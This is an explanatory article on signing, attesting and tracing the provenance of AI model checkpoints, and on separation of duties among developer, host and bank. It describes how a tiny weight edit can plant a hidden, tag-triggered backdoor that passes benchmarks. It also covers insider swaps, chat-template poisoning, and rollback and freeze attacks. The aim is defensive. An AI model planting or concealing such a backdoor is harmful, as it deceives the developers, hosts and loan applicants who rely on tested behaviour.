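# Attested Model Checkpoints and Separation of Duties in AI Infrastructure, and Why Regulators Ask About Them

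## What are attested checkpoints and separation of duties?

An attested checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model with signed claims about that exact copy, such as which training run produced it, which tests it passed and who approved its release. Separation of duties is an older idea from accounting, in which an organisation splits a sensitive task between people so that nobody can complete it alone. A developer combines the two by giving the keys for signing those claims to different people. An engineer who wants to slip a change into a model then has to get past colleagues who hold keys the engineer lacks. Regulators and buyers ask about this because they depend on models whose files they did not make and often cannot inspect.

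### Weights and checkpoints

A trained model is a set of files that consist mostly of numbers called weights. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and internet policy, defines weights as values that the model learns in training and that determine its output for a given input. The code that runs the model mostly multiplies and adds these weights in a fixed order, so someone can change the model's behaviour by changing the weights, without editing the code.

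A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights at one moment. Large training runs can last for weeks on hardware that sometimes fails, so engineers save checkpoints at intervals and restart from the last good one. The copy that goes to customers is a checkpoint too. A project can easily end with many huge, nearly identical files, only one of which the evaluators tested.

Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code. A reviewer who compares two versions of ordinary software line by line can spot a new condition such as "if the application contains this phrase, approve it". Comparing two checkpoints shows only which numbers changed, for example from 0.0132 to 0.0129, and the reviewer can't tell from those numbers what the change was meant to do.

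Changing a tiny fraction of a model's weights can add a hidden behaviour. In *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) started from a published repair to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model with 0.8 billion weights. The repair changed 130,188 weights, about 0.016%, and raised the model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 7.7% to 51.5%. Mendoza-Smith then set the same weights to different values. The new version scored 50.5%, a difference that chance could explain, but it also produced a harmless marker phrase on 268 of 283 prompts that carried a particular tag, and on none of the same prompts without the tag. A recipient who counted the changed weights and reran the benchmark would have mistaken this version for the honest repair. Repeating the construction cost about nine dollars of computing time.

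The experiment shows only that such an edit is possible in one small model with one harmless marker, and Mendoza-Smith claims no more than that. The disguise was also imperfect. On a second set of prompts, look-alike tags triggered the marker 6% of the time, and the data don't rule out a modest loss in instruction following, so broader tests might have revealed a problem. It is not known whether anyone could find such an edit from the weights alone. But the experiment does show that a tiny edit isn't necessarily safe just because the edited model scores well on a test.

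### Hashes and signatures

An edit that escapes every test still changes the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. A toy version shows the principle. Suppose a model has three weights: 12, 7 and 30. Multiply the first by 1, the second by 2 and the third by 3, add the results, and keep the last digit:

12 + 14 + 90 = 116, so the hash is 6.

If someone changes the 7 to an 8, the sum becomes 118 and the hash becomes 8. Anyone who wrote down the 6 can tell that the file has changed, even without a copy of the original.

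The toy hash is easy to cheat, because lowering the 12 to 10 and raising the 7 to 8 makes the sum 116 again. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same number. Mendoza-Smith used hashes to confirm that the edited parts of the honest repair matched the published release.

A hash helps only if it comes from somewhere the attacker cannot reach. A person who can replace a file on a download page can probably replace the hash printed beside it. Signatures deal with this. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, a common signature scheme, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the hash 6, the signer raises it to the seventh power and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

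6⁷ = 279,936, which leaves 30. The signature is 30.

Anyone can check it by cubing the signature and dividing by 33:

30³ = 27,000, which leaves 6, the hash of the original file.

The altered file has the hash 8, so the check fails. To forge a signature for 8, an attacker needs the private number, 7. That is easy to work out here from the factors of 33, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody has a practical way to factor. A real model spans many files, so developers usually sign a manifest that lists every file with its hash.

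A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since someone with the private key signed them, but not that the model is any good. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, acknowledges in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that signing does not by itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. If a dishonest editor signed a checkpoint with a hidden behaviour, the signature would still pass every check. The value of a signature therefore depends heavily on who holds the key and what that person meant by signing.

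### Two meanings of "attestation"

A signature on a bare file could mean "I made this file" or "this file is fit for use", so the signer and the checker have to agree in advance on which. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing the software supply chain, proposes signing an explicit claim about the file instead. The signed statement has a subject, which identifies the file by its hash, and a predicate, which is the claim. For example, an evaluation team might sign the statement "the checkpoint with hash 6 scored 91% on the loan test".

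CoSAI sorts the claims into three kinds. Integrity claims tie a model to its hash, provenance claims describe the process and inputs that produced it, and property claims cover anything else, such as a test score. Each claim includes the name of the party making it. A checker first decides whether to trust that party, then verifies the signature. If the party lied, the signature is still valid, but the checker can stop trusting that party in future.

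SLSA's own term for a signed statement is "software attestation", and the same page warns readers not to confuse it with remote attestation. A remote attestation concerns a running machine. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the internet standards body IETF, divide the work between three roles:

- The attester is the machine in question, which produces evidence about its own state.
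- The verifier compares that evidence with expected values and a policy.
- The relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision.

For example, a bank's system might transact with a machine only after verifying that it is in a good state, or a manufacturer might release the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only after the customer's device passes such a check. The evidence for the check often comes from a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner.

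Either kind of attestation can exist without the other. A cloud company can store a signed checkpoint on disk and answer its customers from a different one, since a signed statement covers a file whether or not anyone runs it. A remote attestation can establish which software a machine has loaded, and in some designs which model, but by itself it doesn't show who trained that model or how they tested it. A buyer who hears that a vendor's models "are attested" should ask which kind the vendor means, because an attested checkpoint strictly needs only signed statements.

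### Separation of duties

The classic example of separation of duties is a purchasing department where one clerk orders goods, another records the delivery, a third enters the invoice and a fourth authorises the payment. A clerk who controlled every step could invent an order and its delivery, then pay a friend for it. When the steps are divided, the same fraud requires accomplices, who may refuse or expose it. Accountants divided duties this way long before they had computers.

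In 1987 David Clark, of MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned separation of duties into a formal model of computer security. They argued that businesses worry more about people falsifying records than about leaked secrets, the main concern of military security policy. In their model, users can act on protected data only through approved programs. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations, each naming a user, a program and the data that the user may change with it, and refuses anything else. Somebody must also certify that the list separates duties, so that no single user can run every step of a purchase. A person who can approve a program may not also run it, because an administrator could otherwise grant himself the step he was missing.

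The paper drew a quick response. Specialists met in Massachusetts that October to lay the groundwork for a model of information integrity, according to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* from NIST, the US standards agency. Nash and Poland examined a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions. It separated duties sensibly but failed both the US government's security criteria and Clark and Wilson's rules. They also considered dynamic separation, where a person's permissions depend on what that person has already done. For example, a clerk may prepare some payments and approve others, but never prepare and approve the same one. AI developers can face the same problem, because an engineer who trains one model may well evaluate the next.

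Separation of duties is now a standard item in security catalogues. NIST lists it as control AC-5 in Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to define access permissions that support the separation. Its stated aim is to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", so two people who agree to cheat can still do so. P-SSCRM's *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, from a framework for software supply-chain risk, overstates the control's effect by suggesting that separation can prevent collusion, but its practical example applies well to AI. An organisation can bar contracted developers from moving their own code from development into production.

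NIST also describes a stricter arrangement, dual authorisation or "two-person control", as enhancement AC-3(2). It requires two people to approve the same step before the system executes it, whereas ordinary separation has different people carry out different steps. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to weigh the risk of delay where safety calls for an immediate response.

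### Rules on paper and rules in the system

An organisation can meet the documentation half of AC-5 with a written policy. Suppose a developer's handbook requires the evaluation team to test every checkpoint before release, but a training engineer's account can still write to the folder that holds the release files. The engineer can overwrite a tested checkpoint even though the handbook forbids it.

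Under a structural rule, the system itself blocks the forbidden act. For instance, the program that loads models could reject any checkpoint without valid signatures from both the evaluation team and the release officer. If the engineer overwrites the file, the program won't load it, because the new file has a new hash that nobody has signed. Clark and Wilson's list of permitted combinations works the same way.

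Structural rules are vulnerable because somebody can change them. If the engineer also administers the loading program or its list of accepted keys, the separation again depends on the engineer keeping a promise. Clark and Wilson's restriction on certifiers addresses this problem, and a careful outsider will want to know which accounts could disable the rule. Software also cannot enforce good judgement, since the loading program accepts a release officer's signature whether or not the officer has read the test reports.

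### A developer, a cloud host and a bank

Suppose a bank buys a model to screen loan applications. The developer's training team trains the model, its evaluation team tests it, and its release officer approves it. A cloud host runs the model, and the bank sends it applications and receives answers. This split is normal. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, notes that the team that trains a foundation model is generally not the team that puts it into production.

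| Party | What it could alter | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Training team | The training data, the code and the weights, before anyone else sees them | That its data and starting checkpoint are the ones it chose |
| Evaluation team | The test results, and the checkpoint too if its accounts can write to storage | That the file under test is the file up for release |
| Release officer | The choice of checkpoint, including an untested one | That the evaluation team really produced the test report, and that it concerns this exact file |
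| Cloud host | The stored files, the software that loads them, and the traffic in and out | That the files arrived intact and that the developer approved them |
| Bank | The instructions and settings it wraps around the model | That its answers come from the approved model, and who tested that model for what |

Now suppose an engineer on the training team wants the model to approve any application containing a certain phrase. If the engineer plants this behaviour before the evaluation, the evaluation team tests the altered checkpoint and the release officer approves it. Every hash matches, so only the tests could catch the change, and Mendoza-Smith's experiment gives reason to doubt that they would.

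The engineer could instead swap the file after the tests are over. CoSAI singles out this gap, between the end of training and publication, as an opportunity for a malicious or compromised insider. The hash of the swapped file won't match the one in the evaluation team's signed statement, so a release officer who compares the two will catch the swap.

The last opportunity to tamper with the model comes on the host's machines, where an attacker needs an accomplice or a stolen account. CoSAI claims that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model, which is fair for a buyer who downloads the files and checks the signatures. But this bank receives only the model's answers, not its files, so it must take the host's word for which model produced them or ask for a remote attestation.

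## How is a checkpoint signed and checked?

The bank's cloud host receives the model's files, although the bank never does. The host can check a signature on the files before loading them, and so can any company that downloads a model to run in-house. A common signature format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer presented in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature that covers all of a model's files, whatever their format or size.

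### Signing the files

Suppose the developer's release officer wants to sign a checkpoint that consists of three files: the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model works on. The signing program hashes each file and lists the results in a manifest. With toy hashes, the manifest might look like this:

| File | Hash |
|---|---|
| Weights | 6 |
| Configuration | 2 |
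| Tokenizer | 9 |

The program then hashes the manifest itself. The toy rule from before (multiply by 1, 2 and 3, add, keep the last digit) gives:

6 + 4 + 27 = 37, so the manifest's hash is 7.

The officer signs the 7 with the same toy RSA key as before:

7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves 28 after division by 33. The signature is 28.

Anyone can cube 28 to get 21,952, which again leaves a remainder of 7. If someone edits the configuration file and its hash becomes 3, the file no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker also updates the manifest to match, the manifest's hash becomes 9 and the signature check fails.

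If each file were signed separately, users could mix and match signed files, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains. An attacker could pair the current weights with last year's tokenizer, and every signature would pass. Signing the whole model as one block prevents this, but then a one-line change to the configuration means hashing everything again. With a manifest, the officer can rehash only the file that changed and sign the new list.

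The manifest protects only the files listed on it. Many publishers sign the weights but leave out the templates, small text files that wrap instructions around a user's message before the model processes it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these files, which open model hubs tend to treat as code that anyone may adapt. The attack fails if the developer signs the whole bundle and the user checks all of it when running the model. Templates belong on the manifest because one that instructs the bank's model to approve certain applicants could do as much damage as edited weights.

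The finished signature file has three layers. The innermost is a signed statement of the kind SLSA describes, with the listed files and their hashes as its subject. An envelope holds the statement and the signature. The outer layer, called a bundle, adds what a checker needs to test the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. The officer publishes this file beside the model, usually as model.sig, without having to modify or repackage the model. The statement's predicate does little more than mark it as a model signature, so claims about training or test results need further signed statements.

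### Checking the signature

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) is the reference tool for OMS, from an open-source project that provides free signing services. It checks a model in roughly this order:

1. It checks the signature on the manifest.
2. It checks that the signer is the one the user expects.
3. It hashes the files on disk and builds a fresh manifest.
4. It compares the two manifests, and the model fails if they differ.

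The signer has to be checked because anyone can generate a key pair and sign a tampered model, and the signature will still verify. People may be tempted to skip this check, so the tool has no default signer, and the user has to supply a key, a certificate or an identity. As with a plain hash, that information should come from somewhere other than the download page.

In a small demonstration, Red Hat signed and checked IBM's Granite 3.2, an open model with 2 billion weights. The first check succeeded. Deleting the configuration file made the next check fail, although the weights were unchanged.

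A program should refuse to load a model if its signature is bad or missing, but the missing case is easier to get wrong. An attacker who can alter the stored files can also delete their signature, and a program that accepts unsigned models will then load the altered files. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, proposes adding signature checks to KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models. In the design's strict mode, any error, including a missing signature or an unreachable server, prevents the model from starting. This lets an attacker with access to storage keep the model from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as better than loading altered files. Another mode, meant for companies that are still switching to signature checks, only prints a warning, and Kliukovkin says it provides no protection. The KServe community was still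 reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

Someone can also change the files after a successful check. Google recommends checking a model when someone uploads it to a hub, when a team selects it for an application, and when another training run starts from it. That still leaves a gap between each check and the model's use. In Kliukovkin's design, the check runs only once, at startup, so a malicious program that shares the model's storage could alter the files afterwards.

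### Establishing who the signer is

OMS does not specify how the checker learns whose key made the signature. The simplest arrangement uses a bare key pair, where the developer gives each customer its public key and the customer stores it. This works offline and involves no outside company.

Key theft is hard to recover from under this arrangement. A thief who copies the private key can make signatures indistinguishable from the developer's, even on files passed off as years old. A bare key also has no built-in way to be cancelled, so the developer has to tell every customer to delete the old key and must re-sign every genuine checkpoint with a new one. A customer who misses the message will keep accepting the thief's models. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the key in a hardware device that signs on request without releasing it, and Sigstore's tool supports such devices. Someone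 who breaks into the attached computer may still be able to make the device sign a bad model.

A certificate chain lets a developer replace its signing key without contacting each customer. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named organisation. The customer trusts a certificate authority, which signs a certificate for each new key the developer uses. If a key is stolen, the authority revokes its certificate by adding it to a published list. This protects only customers whose software checks the list, and a machine on an isolated network may never receive it. Without a trustworthy record of when each signature was made, a customer must either reject everything the stolen key signed, even before the theft, or risk accepting a backdated forgery.

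*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) lists stolen keys, compromised certificate authorities and manipulated timestamps among the threats to model signing. Stolen certificates are also among the top signing-related routes of attack on ordinary software, according to *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024).

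Sigstore removes the need for a long-lived key. The officer's computer makes a fresh key pair, and the officer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links the new public key to that account and typically expires after about ten minutes. The computer signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's transparency log, a searchable public record. The computer can then delete the private key. An automated training pipeline can sign the same way under its own identity.

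The log records when each entry arrived, so a customer can establish years later that the officer signed before the certificate expired. A tree of hashes makes secret edits to the log detectable. Suppose the log has four entries. The log's software hashes each one, combines the first two hashes into one and the last two into another, and combines those into a single root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of the fourth entry and the combined hash of the first two, and the customer recomputes the root. For a log with a billion entries, such a proof needs only about 30 hashes. If the operator rewrote an old entry, the new tree would no longer extend the old one, and anyone who had kept an earlier root could detect the change.

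A thief who steals a temporary key has only minutes to use it, but one who takes over the officer's account doesn't need the key, because Sigstore will issue a new certificate to whoever logs in. The forged signature then passes every check, but only if it is in the log, where the developer can notice an unplanned signing event. The developer can then recover the account but can't delete the log entry, so it has to tell customers to refuse the hash the thief signed.

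The log exposes a rogue insider who releases models as if the company had signed them only if a colleague watches it, and customers may load the model before anyone reacts. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* overstates this protection by suggesting that the log stops such releases. Sigstore advises signers in its documentation to monitor the log for their own identity. If the insider is the release officer, the entry will look like any other release, and a second signer is needed to catch it.

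Google makes the similarly strong claim that a public log rules out split-view attacks, in which one customer receives a different model from everyone else. A dishonest developer could still sign two versions and log both, but the second signature would be visible and the customer could ask about it.

Some developers won't want a public record of models they haven't announced. They can run a private copy of Sigstore, but then outsiders can't monitor its log for them.

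### Old checkpoints with valid signatures

Suppose version 3 of the bank's model approves any application that contains a certain phrase, and the developer fixes this in version 4. In a rollback attack, an attacker with access to the host's storage restores version 3 with its original signature. Every check passes because the files are intact, the signer is correct and the log entry is genuine. As Kliukovkin points out, a plain signature check accepts anything the permitted signer has ever signed, so the attacker could also swap in a different model from the same developer.

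The most direct defence is to pin the hash. The host's settings contain the hash of version 4's manifest, and the loading program rejects any checkpoint whose manifest has a different hash. This catches any substitution, even one with a valid signature, but somebody has to update the pinned hash at every release. An attacker who can edit the settings can pin version 3 instead, so the host should not let the same account edit both the settings and the stored files.

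Under a looser rule, the host checks the model's name and version in the signed statement and accepts only version 4 or later of the loan model. New releases then load without anyone changing the settings. But if version 4 breaks in production, the host can't return to version 3 without an exception, which attackers could also exploit.

The host cannot learn from either rule that version 5 exists. An attacker who blocks the announcement can keep the host on version 4 indefinitely, which security engineers call a freeze attack. Software update systems handle this with a signed list of current versions that expires after a short time, so an out-of-date list fails the check. Kliukovkin's design includes pins and checks on names and, where available, versions, but leaves freshness as an open question.

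### How long hashing takes

Each full check requires reading the entire model. A model with 700 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 1.4 TB. If one processor hashes 2 GB per second, the time is:

1,400 GB ÷ 2 GB/s = 700 seconds, or about 12 minutes.

Sixteen such streams in parallel would need:

1,400 GB ÷ 32 GB/s = 44 seconds.

Each step of an ordinary hash function depends on the one before, so sixteen processors can't split the work of hashing one file. Sigstore's tool can instead cut large files into shards and hash each shard separately. With 1 GB shards, the example has 1,400 hashes of 32 bytes each, less than 45 kB in all. The signer and the checker must cut the files in the same way or the hashes won't match.

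Hashing in 44 seconds also requires storage that can deliver 32 GB per second. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, timed sharded hashing on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory. Llama-3.1-8B, at 30 GB, took about one second. Llama-3.1-405B, at 2,276 GB, took 32 minutes, or about 1.2 GB per second, because it did not fit in memory and the disk became the bottleneck. At that speed the 1.4 TB checkpoint would take about 20 minutes, longer than the single stream takes in the example. Signing added only about half a second, mostly for contacting the log, and checking the signature added about 6 milliseconds.

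*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the hashing to GPUs, the processors that run most large models, and hashes the weights after loading them into GPU memory. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, its fastest method was generally between 11 and 269 times as fast as the baseline on a 64-core AMD processor. The 269-fold speedup was with SHA-3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, for which recent processors have special instructions, the speedup was at most about 30-fold on the same GPU and reached 52-fold on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

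These multiples probably overstate the GPU's advantage. The baseline hashed each model as one sequential stream and took up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, the largest model tested (1.6 billion weights, 8.6 GB). Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a model more than three times that size in about a second without a GPU, although on a larger server. Much of Sentry's gain may therefore come from hashing in parallel, which ordinary processors can also do. The 1.4 TB checkpoint is about 160 times the size of GPT2-XL, so the test doesn't show how the method would perform at that scale.

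Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel Labs, wrote hashing code for Intel's Xe GPUs and say it cuts the time for a 100 GB model from "minutes to seconds". That is plausible for weights already in GPU memory, but the weights must first be copied there. Spoczynski and Melara give a speed of 32 GB per second for PCIe 5.0, a standard link between main memory and a GPU. At that speed, copying 1.4 TB over one link takes 44 seconds, as long as the sixteen streams need to hash it. A model of that size would normally be spread over many GPUs with their own links, which shortens the wait, and the host has to move the weights anyway to run the model.

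The better argument for GPU hashing is security. If the main processor checks the files and then copies them to the GPU, an attacker with access to that path can alter the weights after the check. Hashing the copy in GPU memory checks the weights the model will use. The bank still has to trust the host to run the check and report the result correctly.

For many hosts, the fastest method is to hash the files as they arrive. Kliukovkin tested this on a modest cloud server with a slow disk, where downloading 140 GB took 37 minutes. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing in a separate pass afterwards added 53%, about 20 minutes, because the server had to read the whole model from disk again. Speed is therefore not a good reason for a host that downloads its models to skip the hash check.

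### Who signs, and who checks

Among the large model catalogues, NVIDIA's NGC has adopted signing most fully. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes there, and a badge marks the signed ones. One of its examples is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signed that copy, so the signature can't establish that Meta released the same files. Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions also download its certificate from NGC's own server. A cautious user would compare it with a copy from elsewhere, in case an attacker has taken over the server.

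OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, automatically signs each model during upload under the uploader's identity, then checks the signature and displays the result. Model authors don't have to do anything new. But the protection starts only at upload, so it doesn't detect when an engineer swaps the file between evaluation and release.

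Hugging Face is by far the largest of these hubs, with over 2.5 million public models in February 2026 according to RUSI, a British security think tank. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains how authors can sign their changes with keys they manage themselves and earn a "Verified" badge, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite earlier research that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of the hub's models.

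In June 2026, Hugging Face also made uploads safer by letting automated build systems publish models without a stored access token (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). Thieves can use stolen tokens to upload models under someone else's name, and researchers had earlier found 1,681 leaked tokens. However, the change doesn't give people who download a model a signature to check.

It is harder to tell whether the leading AI labs sign their checkpoints. Maruseac and colleagues thank contributors from Google, Meta and Microsoft, among others, but helping to write a signing format doesn't show that a company uses it for its own releases. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to their models and keep the files. Their customers have no files to verify, so any signatures on those checkpoints would mainly be useful to the labs' own staff and their cloud hosts.

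Nobody seems to have published a count of how often people check model signatures, but the evidence from ordinary software is discouraging. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) recounts earlier studies of PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. In 2016, only about 4% of PyPI projects listed a signature, and a 2023 review found that many signatures could not be verified, for example because the public key was missing. If many users had been checking, they would presumably have complained. PyPI's maintainers eventually dropped support for those signatures.

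For models, Kliukovkin reports that checking when a host downloads the files is still manual. Under NVIDIA's instructions, the user installs a tool, downloads the model and its signature, fetches the certificate and runs the check. Many people will probably look for the badge instead. The badge helps against a stranger who impersonates NVIDIA on the hub, but not against someone who has broken into the hub, who may be able to display a badge on anything.

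## How can a signed record show where a checkpoint came from?

A valid signature on the loan model's files shows that the release officer signed them, but not which data the training team used or which older checkpoint the team started from. To record this, the developer can have whoever runs each step in making the model sign a statement listing the hashes of all the step's inputs and outputs. The output of one step is an input to the next, so the statements form a chain that records the model's provenance.

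### Linking four checkpoints

Suppose the training team saved four checkpoints on the way to the release. It saved A halfway through general training on text, B at the end of general training, C after fine-tuning on past loan applications, and D after a final round of training to correct some mistakes. The signed statements might contain the following, with toy hashes in brackets:

| Step | Signed by | Inputs | Output |
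|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Data team | Raw loan records (2) | Cleaned loan records (5) |
| General training, first half | Training team | Text collection (4) | Checkpoint A (3) |
| General training, second half | Training team | Checkpoint A (3), text collection (4) | Checkpoint B (8) |
| Fine-tuning | Training team | Checkpoint B (8), cleaned loan records (5) | Checkpoint C (1) |
| Correction | Training team | Checkpoint C (1), corrected cases (7) | Checkpoint D (6) |
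| Evaluation | Evaluation team | Checkpoint D (6), loan test (0) | Test report: 91% |

An auditor hashes the released file, gets 6, and looks for the statement with 6 as its output. That statement lists checkpoint C, with hash 1, as an input, so the auditor next looks for the statement with 1 as its output, and continues this way back to the text collection. At each step, the auditor checks the signature and whether the signer was supposed to run that step.

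Suppose an engineer replaces B with an altered checkpoint whose hash is 9. If the swap happens before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning program reads the altered file and records 9 as its input. No statement lists 9 as an output, so the auditor can't trace the release back any further. If the swap happens after fine-tuning, C and D are unaffected, and the auditor will notice it only by hashing the stored copy of B.

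If the chain links only the files, someone can replace a signed statement without breaking it. Suppose a publisher complains that the text collection contains its books, and the training team signs a new statement that A came from a different collection. The hash of A is still 3, so the new statement also fits the chain. The developer can prevent this by including in each statement the hashes of the earlier statements it builds on. B's statement then contains the hash of A's original statement, and the replacement doesn't match it.

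### Formats for the record

The statement inside an OMS signature follows a format from in-toto, an open-source project for supply-chain security. In-toto's *Statement layer specification*, now at version 1.0, gives each statement a subject, a predicate and a field that identifies the kind of claim, so that software can interpret it. For the fine-tuning step, the subject would be checkpoint C, and the predicate would list the loan records, the training code and B.

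Software matches a statement to a file by hash, so renaming another file "checkpoint C" does not make the statement apply to it. A statement may list several hashes of one file, computed with different functions, and a match on any one of them is enough. A checker should therefore refuse outdated hash functions, because an attacker may be able to use them to prepare two files with the same hash.

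The format does not specify what the predicate must contain. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) suggests that a training statement should cover the datasets and how the team sampled them, the scripts, the software versions, the settings and random seeds, the type of chip, and the hashes of the logs and outputs. Under this proposal, a company would quarantine any model that arrived without enough of this evidence. The work is a position paper without experiments, and the in-toto project describes its framework for such statements as still under development.

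Each in-toto statement in the example covers one step, whereas a bill of materials lists the ingredients of a whole product. CycloneDX is a format for such lists, and its version 1.7, defined in Ecma International's standard ECMA-424, covers machine-learning models. An example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* lists a text-to-speech model's architecture, its training dataset and the older model it was developed from. But the example identifies that older model only by name and version, without a hash, so an entry like it would not expose the swap of checkpoint B. OWASP, the security foundation behind CycloneDX, published the first edition of its *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* only in March 2026.

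*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of statements that runs from the training data to each answer. The developer hashes every training document, combines the hashes into a tree like the one in Sigstore's log, and signs the root together with details such as the licences. Further statements, each containing the hash of the one before it, cover the weights, any quantised copy, the deployment and every output. In principle, the bank could trace a single loan decision back to a signed description of the training data.

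With the tree of hashes, the developer can also prove that a document was in the collection without revealing the others. There is no similarly short proof that a document was absent, which a publisher would often care about more. Sharif's draft defines no statement for fine-tuning or evaluation, so it would need an extension to cover checkpoints C and D. Sharif acknowledges that anyone who steals the provider's root key can forge the whole chain.

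The draft has little official standing. It appeared on the IETF's website in March 2026, but individuals can submit such drafts without the IETF's endorsement, and this version expired on 2 October 2026.

In 2025, CoSAI proposed three levels of maturity for model signing. At the first, developers sign the finished model files. At the second, they also link each model's signature to the signatures of the models and other components it depends on. At the third, they add structured claims about how they made the model, and a customer's software can check those claims against a policy. If a model is biased, auditors could then trace the bias to the dataset or step that caused it.

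CoSAI's governing board approved the proposal, but it is not a formal standard. The signing library it recommends did not yet support signed provenance, which its developers planned for later releases. CoSAI's main success story, NVIDIA's signed catalogue, seems to be at the first level. A talk listed for an October 2026 event by OpenSSF (2026) still describes AI models as outside SLSA, in-toto and software bills of materials. This slightly overstates the gap, since OMS uses in-toto's format, but it suggests few developers publish full chains.

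### False statements with valid signatures

The engineer who swapped checkpoint B could instead have written the fine-tuning statement by hand, listing 8 as the input although the program read the file with hash 9. Every link would then match and every signature would be valid. An auditor who checks them verifies who made the statement, but not whether it is true, so a training team could also list a licensed dataset and train on a pirated one.

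Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh (2026), in *Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI*, suggest publishing the hashes of the training data in a log before training starts. The team can't switch the record to a more presentable dataset afterwards, but it can still train on data other than what it logged. Their prototype signs a checkpoint and logs a dataset identifier without checking that the team used that dataset.

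It helps if the engineer doesn't write the statement at all. SLSA grades the systems that build software partly on this point, and Google (2023) proposed applying SLSA to machine-learning models, with a training run in place of a software build. SLSA's *Build* specification has four levels:

| Level | Who produces the record | What it takes to falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nobody | There is no record |
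| L1 | The build platform, possibly without a signature | Trivial |
| L2 | A hosted platform, which signs it | A deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one |
| L3 | A hardened platform, which keeps the signing key away from users' code | A flaw in the platform that most attackers could not exploit |

At L2, the engineer's own training script might be able to reach the signing key and use it to sign a false record. L3 prevents this and also keeps training runs from interfering with one another. SLSA is now at version 1.2. Tan and colleagues criticize it for largely omitting the origin of training data, which matters far more for a model than for ordinary software.

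In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) at Ghent University describe a training platform they built on this principle. They criticise the descriptions that usually accompany models as self-declared. On their platform, a user uploads a dataset, a model and settings, but cannot run code. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a bill of materials in CycloneDX format. Hashing and signing took about 0.4 seconds per job, compared with 13 to 231 seconds for training. The test ran on a single computer, and a large model would take much longer to hash.

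The platform's main drawback is that it accepts only pre-approved workflows for classification and regression in TensorFlow, one of several machine-learning frameworks. An AI lab whose engineers keep rewriting their training code could hardly work that way. It also doesn't yet link its bills of materials into a chain, and its users have to trust whoever operates it, because one key signs everything.

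Intel's *Atlas* framework (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) is designed to reduce the need to trust the operator. It runs the training code inside a trusted execution environment, which also generates the signing key. Software running alongside the training job hashes the job's inputs and outputs and signs a statement. That statement includes the hashes of the statements for the inputs, which closes the loophole with the text collection. The statements go into a log, where a verifier can trace a model back as far as its policy requires.

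The prototype combines existing parts: Kubeflow, which runs machine-learning pipelines; Intel's TDX, the trusted execution environment; a modified version of Sigstore's log; and C2PA, a format for tracing the origin of photos and videos. Spoczynski and colleagues tried it while fine-tuning BERT (an older language model) and a model that ranks search results. The prototype added less than 8% to training time, and caching and parallel checks cut verification time by up to half compared with their unoptimised version. They call these results preliminary and don't give detailed measurements.

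Atlas has a more serious gap in its hardware coverage. TDX protects programs on the main processor, but large models are trained mostly on GPUs. Spoczynski and colleagues protect the data passing between the two but leave fuller coverage to future GPUs that can attest to their own state. Until then, the hardware cannot fully attest to the computation that produces the weights.

### Repeating part of the training

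A third-party auditor can also test a claim without trusting the developer's platform or hardware. The auditor loads checkpoint A, repeats some of the training on the same text in the same order, and compares the result with what the training team saved. Proof-of-Learning, an earlier method, works this way. The training team has to keep intermediate checkpoints and a record of which data it used between them.

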